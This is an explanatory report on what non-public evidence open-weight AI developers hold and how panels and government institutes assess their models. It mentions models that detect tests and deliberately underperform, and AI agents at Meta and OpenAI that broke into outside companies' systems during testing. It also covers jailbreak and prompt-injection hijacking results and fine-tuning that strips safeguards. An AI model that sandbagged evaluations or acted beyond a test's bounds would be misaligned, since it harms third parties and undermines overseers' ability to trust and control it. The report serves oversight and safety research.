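# Why open-weight AI developers differ in their incentives to share non-public evidence with international panels

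## What do international panels want from AI developers, and what does "open-weight" mean?

International panels on artificial intelligence (AI) are groups of experts from many countries who assess, for governments, what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. Private companies hold much of the information these panels need. A model's developer knows what data it trained the model on, which faults its staff found during development and how the model performed in the company's own tests. If the model runs on the company's servers, the developer also knows what people use it for. Outsiders learn what the developer chooses to publish and what some laws require it to disclose.

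Developers also differ in how much of a model they release. Some let customers use it only through a service. Others publish its weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have all published weights. They still hold non-public evidence, meaning information about a model or its use that is known only to the developer and anyone it has told. A company that gives its models away may have different reasons to withhold that evidence than a company that sells access to them.

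### Two panels that can ask but not compel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 recommended candidates in February 2026. No more than two members share a nationality. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of governments or firms, and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The United States and China each have two nationals on the panel and France has one, so the home countries of all four developers have at least one national on it.

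Each year the panel synthesises existing research to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field, and presents its assessment at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states. Between annual reports it may publish briefs on single topics, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It does not make or enforce rules and, unlike the European Union's scientific panel, has no regulator to back it. Because it relies on existing research, the panel sees unpublished test results only if someone volunteers them, most naturally during the informal consultations.

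The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). In September it added a brief on an incident at OpenAI, a mainly closed developer, whose AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then encouraged experts from the leading AI laboratories and from safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A company could decline without breaking any rule.

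*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary, and an assessment takes six or seven years. Its author, Oweke, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke explains that the AI panel's founding resolution left a good deal open because governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. Presumably that includes any rules on how to receive and protect companies' confidential records, which a cautious legal department may well want to read before it shares anything. Oweke also counts four panel members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. They probably know better than most what such firms hold, but serving in a personal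 capacity gives them no right to share their employers' files.

The older of the two bodies is the expert group behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Bengio chairs this group too, and two of its senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN panel. More than 30 people write the report and decide its contents. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft. The countries that Bengio and colleagues name include China and France but not the United States. The group's scope is narrower than the UN panel's, covering only risks from the most capable general-purpose models, which can do a wide variety of tasks. The writers make no policy recommendations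 and have no power to demand evidence.

Companies take part by reviewing the draft. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 of them, including Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include Mistral or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, although two professors at Tsinghua University are senior advisers. These absences support few conclusions, because reviewers can comment on a text without revealing anything, and the list doesn't show whom the organisers invited.

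### The evidence that only developers hold

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an information asymmetry between companies and society. Companies largely design the methods for testing their own models' safety. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent assessment like that for drugs and aircraft, the panel writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

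The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its sentence about goodwill, so the two bodies did not reach that finding independently. The earlier report is more specific about what is missing. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up during development, and how their models did in internal evaluations, which are tests of abilities and risks that developers run themselves and need not publish. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. Outsiders also cannot check a company's account of a leading model by rebuilding it, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep data secret, such as security and intellectual property, but note that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed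 material.

A panel would want more than the finished model, including information about its training data. A developer can filter dangerous material, such as knowledge about biological threats, out of the data before training begins, so the model never learns it. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, removing harmful examples was ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Filtering is therefore one of the few protections that might last in a model whose weights anyone can alter. The evidence of whether a developer filtered its data, and how thoroughly, is in the developer's own records.

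Published test scores do not fill the gap. The answers may have been in a model's training data, and many standard tests are now too easy to distinguish between very capable models. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and deliberately do worse. The UN panel observes that evaluators increasingly keep their test questions private so that models cannot train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can grade what companies publish, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, and still know little about what the companies keep private.

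The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI favours continuous measurement after models are released, in which developers might supply anonymised, aggregate usage data, alongside incident reports and users' own accounts. It would also like developers to give national statisticians more access, because official statistics cannot yet track AI's effects on jobs, wages and productivity. There is no common standard for analysing usage without compromising users' privacy.

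When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, the developer cannot see how it is used, so the panel expects the developer to know less about its use. A closed developer has usage records, which it may share or withhold. An open-weight developer has no such records for downloaded copies, though it may have them for any service it runs itself. If it answers a request for misuse reports with "we do not know", it may be telling the truth, but a panel would have trouble distinguishing that answer from a refusal.

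Open-weight models are easier for outside researchers to study in one respect. Some methods for detecting deception depend on activations, the numbers a model computes while it works on a question. Researchers can read these directly in a model they have downloaded, but with a closed model they need the company to grant them special access.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The UN panel sorts models into four kinds by how much their developers release. In its table, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.

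| Kind of model | What outsiders receive | Outsiders' control | Developer's ability to curb misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary (closed) | Nothing substantial; the weights stay private | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights; outsiders can adapt the model but not reproduce it | Medium | Almost none; others can fine-tune the model for malicious purposes |
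| Open-source | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none; others can fine-tune or retrain the model for malicious purposes |
| Open development (rare) | The whole process, as an open collaboration | Maximum | Almost none; others can fine-tune or retrain the model for malicious purposes |

The developer's ability to curb misuse drops sharply from the first row to the second and stays the same after that. The rows from the second down differ in how much outsiders learn about how the model was made. A developer that publishes only the weights has therefore given up nearly all of its control over misuse but shared only part of what it knows about the model.

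The UN panel's table is rather coarse at the closed end. Bengio and colleagues use a seven-step scale with four kinds of closed model: those outsiders cannot use at all, those they can use through an app or website, those programmers can call from their own software, and those customers can also fine-tune through the developer's service. Customers who can fine-tune a model have some control, but the UN panel's table gives them none. At the other end, developers of fully open models release training data and code together with the weights and put no restrictions on use. Models one step below, such as BLOOM, which the BigScience research consortium built, are released with all three but under a restrictive licence.

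People often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", and the UN panel does so in places. This loose usage matters when counting what a company has disclosed. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with weights and the code to run them, but without the training code and under a licence with restrictive conditions. Bengio and colleagues count them as open-weight.

Developers also cannot recall weights they have published. A site that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere. If the developer later corrects a fault, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

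### What the four developers publish, as of October 2026

Companies that release the weights of some models but not others are usually called hybrid developers. OpenAI has been one since August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models, its first with open weights since 2019.

Meta is the clearest case among the four. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, and on 15 October it published the weights of a version of its Muse Spark model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The new release has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and can run on two Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) bases the claim in its title on the company's own tests, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي*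 (2026). Outside the company, Lambert (2026) also ranks the model first among American open models, by a wide margin, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

Arab48 reported that Meta's strongest models, called Muse Wonder, remain available only through its own services. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to prepare it for use outside the controls on those services. Meta is therefore an open-weight developer for Muse Spark Open and a closed developer for Muse Wonder, and there is no reason to expect it to respond the same way if a panel asks for internal test results on both.

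Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but had not released the weights when Lambert wrote on 17 October. Lambert wrote as though they would follow. Until they do, outsiders have to rely on Mistral's account of the model, much as they would with a closed developer.

The evidence of openness is older for DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models ranked highest among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still credited the two model families with giving open AI a powerful push worldwide. But a company's past releases do not determine whether its next model will be open, as Meta and Mistral have both shown this autumn, so anyone dealing with DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to ask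 about each model separately.

The two Chinese companies also matter to the panels because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Without two American models released that October, Muse Spark Open and Beam (Reflection's first model), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would outrank the best Western one, by Lambert's count. Chinese developers therefore hold much of the non-public evidence about the strongest open-weight models, and none of them reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*.

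Releasing a model's weights may weaken both a developer's motive to withhold evidence and the pressure on it to share. A closed developer has a commercial motive for silence, because an account of how it built and tested a model might help a rival build a similar one. That motive should be weaker for a company that has published the weights, at least for whatever rivals could work out from them anyway. But a closed developer also runs the service, so a regulator or large customer can make use of the model conditional on answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model if the answers are bad. After an open-weight release, nobody can recall the copies, including the developer, so a government can no longer press for answers by threatening to stop their use.

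## What can outsiders learn from the weights alone?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without asking permission. A panel could run its own tests, but it would more likely cite those of a technical institute. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested several open-weight models this way since 2025.

### From a download to a measurement

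CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail how CAISI tested an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models for the US government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's service, Z.ai could not see the questions or adjust the answers.

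CAISI then checked its own set-up, since a badly configured model scores worse than it should. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. Using the settings Z.ai recommends, CAISI repeated two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. It reproduced both scores, which confirmed its set-up and Z.ai's two claims.

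CAISI then ran its own choice of tests, covering cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking (where instructions hidden in an email or document make the model act against its user), and refusal of dangerous requests. Z.ai had published no results in any of these areas. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

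To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 results, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve a task about three times in four if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time. The "gap" that these institutes report is the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earlier closed model it matches.

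Researchers can also record a downloaded model's activations over many prompts and search for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour, such as giving a false answer that contradicts information the model has. If the pattern predicts the behaviour on new prompts, it may work as a detector. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, however, consists of test scores and refusal rates, with no analysis of activations.

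Outsiders find it harder to estimate what the model could do for a hostile user, who can alter it to get past its refusals. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the refusals intact and calls the safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. In a stricter test, the institute would retrain a copy for harm in a secure laboratory and measure what the copy can do.

OpenAI examined its gpt-oss models for tampering before release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. An institute with enough computing power could run this kind of test on any published weights.

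Such a test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, a point Zhang takes from the machine-learning professor David Krueger. A determined attacker may try harder or longer than the institute did. The model may also have hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger could run thousands of prompts without finding it.

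### What the American and British institutes found

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

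The US administration's AI plan ordered CAISI's work, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A panel should bear that in mind when it cites CAISI. Still, CAISI has also published results that reflect well on DeepSeek. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

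That later evaluation is also the clearest check on a developer's own account. In DeepSeek's published tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks in advance, so that the results could not influence the choice, and found the model about eight months behind. V4 Pro's performance was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5 than to that of the newer models DeepSeek had compared it with.

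*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyberattacks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

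| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closest earlier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
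| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates an overall gap of 4 to 7 months from these cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the simulated network as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The simulated network also has no defenders, unlike a well-protected real one. AISI made limited effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Even so, two institutes working from public weights reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber skills without Z.ai's help.

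### Does openness replace cooperation?

If institutes can do all this unaided, a panel would seem to need less cooperation from an open-weight developer than from a closed one. CAISI's methods support this. To measure the maximum capabilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, CAISI ran versions with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so the companies presumably supplied them. For GLM-5.2, CAISI only had to download the weights.

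Outsiders can learn a lot from the weights alone about what a model can do once it is released, but only about the downloaded model, not the service the developer runs with it. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The stakes are also somewhat lower for open-weight models, because the most capable models are closed. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the skill. The gap for Chinese models might have been as wide as nine months by late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A panel therefore still has to ask closed developers about the newest dangers.

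Timing is a more serious weakness. An institute that waits for the weights can't influence the decision to release them. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came five weeks after. Late findings about a closed model can still change what people use. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI restored an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

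Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Moonshot opened it as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it in between and published on 23 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2. On a benchmark that asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%. (CAISI's own report that month had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.)

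The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. There was an eleven-day interval before the release because Moonshot chose to sell access first, and a panel has no power to require such an interval.

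Running the tests is cheap for a government. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at the simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for either Opus model. It is harder to find servers large enough for these models and staff who can set them up quickly, and to write private tests. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that early in 2026 even NIST was looking for contractors to host open-weight models for CAISI. NIST wanted companies that could get a newly released model running quickly and would keep none of the data. The UN panel would depend on what better-equipped institutes decide to test.

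It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. They usually compare the model's scores on public and private benchmarks. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% and Opus 4.6 at 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. DeepSeek's wider gap on PortBench could come from training on the public questions, or from weakness at PortBench's task of rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek's model also trailed, 32% to 46%, on hacking puzzles from a public website, where contamination should have helped it. Only a search of the training data, which DeepSeek holds, could settle the matter.

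The same difficulty affects most questions about how a developer made a model. Casper and colleagues report that some researchers greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats by filtering its training data, but that filtering was ineffective in a test with gpt-oss. They say the difference is hard to explain because model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, often omit how much data the developer removed.

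In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified either figure. Once the weights are out, an institute can measure how well K3.1 Pro attacks software, but it cannot measure the effect of the filtering unless Moonshot also shares the unfiltered version. A panel would need that comparison to recommend filtering to others.

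Outsiders also can't tell from the weights who is using a model. Download counts help a little. By CAISI's count, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. But one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people also share copies directly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which is investigating Chinese models as a threat to the United States, found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. An international panel has far less power to demand answers than the committee does, and the missing records may not exist in any one place.

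## What evidence does the developer still hold after release?

After publishing a model's weights, a developer still has its records of how it made and tested the model, and whatever it knows about how people use it. Its training and test records are the same kind that a closed developer keeps, but its records of use are thinner because some of the use happens on computers it does not control. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so for most such models this evidence is in company files.

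### Training records

Training records show where a model's training text, code and images came from, what the developer removed, and how much computing power the training took. They also cover data the developer licensed, data from its own users, and text generated by other models.

A panel could use the developer's list of training data sources to check which languages the data covers. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI development reflects only a small fraction of them, according to the UN panel. A panel could also search the data itself for test questions to settle disputes about contamination. Outsiders can recover small parts of the list. If a downloaded model completes an obscure passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because a model can train on a text without memorising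 it. A publisher that licensed its archive knows what it sold, but not what else the developer used. Lawsuits over data give developers a further reason to keep the full list private.

Data from users is even harder to trace. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer that connects its own interface to the site receives every request sent to its models, but if another company runs the model, the developer can ask for only 20% of the data. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that also had models on the site. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the site's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.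 Its performance on other tasks improved little. Anyone who cites an Arena ranking would therefore want to know whether the developer trained on Arena data, which the weights don't reveal.

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. The UN panel observes that access to leading models increasingly matters for building the next ones. If a developer distilled a rival's model, a high score is weaker evidence that it could have reached that level alone. This matters to a panel that tracks which countries can build advanced AI. Researchers can sometimes work out which base model a fine-tuned variant descends from, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. But they do this by tracing altered copies of weights, and distillation copies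 a model's answers rather than its weights.

### Why the filtering record matters

Once a model is released, its safety training is the main protection that goes with it, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training. Filtering the training data can give longer-lasting protection, so the developer's filtering record is evidence of what malicious users could make the model do, which ordinary tests of the published model may miss.

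In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection filtering training data gives. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the whole collection. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, then repeated some of the remaining text to make up the length.

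To build the filter, the researchers had a large language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the main collection. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training data and kept those it judged harmless. This cut the share removed from that part from 9.36% to 4.96%. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

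The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, though they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

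The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke those added safeguards, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous material.

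The models were small, and the test covered facts, not the practical skill of making a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, and every defence failed when the researchers combined such information with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add that filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets toxic language or a narrow topic. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

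An institute can repeat the attack on any model it has downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end chips, but the same attack on Muse Spark Open, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, would take far more equipment. If hazardous knowledge came back after a few hundred steps, the institute could conclude that the model had it all along. But no result would show how many topics the developer had filtered, whether it had covered languages other than English, or how many dangerous documents had slipped through. Other developers would need those details to copy the method.

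In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues listed developers that had publicly mentioned filtering, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result. O'Brien and colleagues published their own data, filtering code and models, so outsiders can check each step of their work.

Outsiders can estimate part of the computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about

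C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in use at a time and D is the number of training tokens. For one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²². Anyone can work out N from the published files. D is in the training records, and outsiders know it only if the developer reports it. The rule also leaves out failed runs, experiments and the computing used to write artificial training data. A panel would want the full total to judge who can afford to build such a model. If the developer rented its computers, the company that owns them also has a record of how long they ran.

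### Internal evaluations

A company tests many versions of a model during development and usually publishes results only for the one it releases. It still holds the scores of earlier and abandoned versions, the results from before safety training, and any test results it chose not to publish. A panel would want these partly because a published score may be the best of many attempts.

Meta's preparations for Llama 4, an open-weight model family released in April 2025, are the best-documented case. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 Chatbot Arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under temporary names. They counted 27 from Meta and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate image ranking brought Meta's total to 43. The site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. It did not guarantee that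 the version it ranked was the one the developer offered to the public.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score is honest. Each score is an estimate, β̂, of a version's true skill, with some random error. If a developer tests N versions of similar quality and publishes the highest score, then on average

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ],

so the published score tends to be higher than the score of a version chosen in advance. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a random error of about 10 points. The best of them will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain may come from finding a better model.

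The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues report their simulation results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Their experiment on the live site is easier to interpret. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

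Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of Meta's private versions, so their count of those versions does not show how much Meta gained. Meta probably still has the scores, and so do the people who run the site. Nobody can recover them from the Llama 4 weights, which Meta published only for the versions it chose. A panel interested in this history could ask both Meta and the site.

Outsiders can come closer to reproducing the results from before safety training by stripping the safeguards from the published weights. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. An institute can measure that gap only after release. However, Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, though this is the company's own account because Z.ai co-wrote the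 guide. Those partners may therefore hold results that Z.ai has not released.

Some test records describe events that nobody can repeat. On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for Meta, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model internet access. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz). *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Meta's statement named neither the model nor the company it hacked. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

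Meta promised a full account of the incident once it had the facts. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold (2026) reports that Irregular said it involved neither an escape from the test environment nor a sophisticated attack. Outsiders would need the logs to check that description. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta could contain its models and detect unusual behaviour, and asked how it decided to reduce safeguards for a test. Meta's internal records would contain the answers.

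A panel would want the log of the model's actions, the settings of the test environment, and an account of who noticed the breach and when. Meta and Irregular presumably have most of this, and the company that the model hacked has records of what changed in its systems. About ten weeks after the disclosure, Meta published the weights of an open version of Muse Spark. Even if that version were identical to the tested one, an institute that repeated the exercise would see a new series of actions against a different target. It could learn how likely such a breach is, but not what happened to the hacked company in July or August.

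Irregular may be worth approaching directly. Its tests were also involved in the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI that Griffin and Metz describe, so one contractor has evidence about at least three developers. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it had earlier run Meta's original Muse Spark on two private sets of hacking tests. Its contracts probably limit what it can share. The records can also be very large. Hamit reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to identify its own incidents, so a panel might get more use from a careful review by someone with access than from the raw files.

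### Misuse reports

Misuse reports describe harmful or forbidden uses of a model, based on logs, complaints and investigations. A panel would want these reports to learn which of the harms that experts fear are happening. The UN panel says, for example, that the extent of the risk from AI-assisted biological attacks is still poorly understood. For an open-weight model, who holds this evidence depends on where the model runs.

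When people use the developer's own app or paid interface, the developer can log their requests, link them to accounts and close the accounts of people who break the rules. It can know as much about this use as a closed developer would, but a business that builds a product on the interface need not tell the developer what its customers do with the answers.

When people use the model through an inference host, a company that runs it on its own servers and sells access, the host can keep the logs, and the developer can see them only if the host agrees. Some customers want hosts that keep no data, as NIST did when it looked for companies to run models for CAISI. A panel would have to approach each host separately, and some would have no logs to share.

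Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can see what people upload and how often others download it, but not what happens afterwards. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A platform can find some of these variants among its uploads, but Tse and colleagues point out that people often upload altered copies without the original model's restrictions on use.

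When someone runs the model on a private machine, no outside party logs its use. The user could keep a record, but a fraudster has no reason to share it. On this lack of outside records, Tse and colleagues cite NIST's March 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They also cite Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. Meta benefits from that view because it lowers what others can expect from the company, but the view is correct for private copies.

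Some of the evidence a panel wants from open-weight developers does not exist. Meta does not know how often criminals have used Llama, and nobody else has the full figure. A developer could provide anonymised totals from its own service, as the UN panel would like, but those totals would probably understate misuse because someone planning a crime has good reason to run the model privately.

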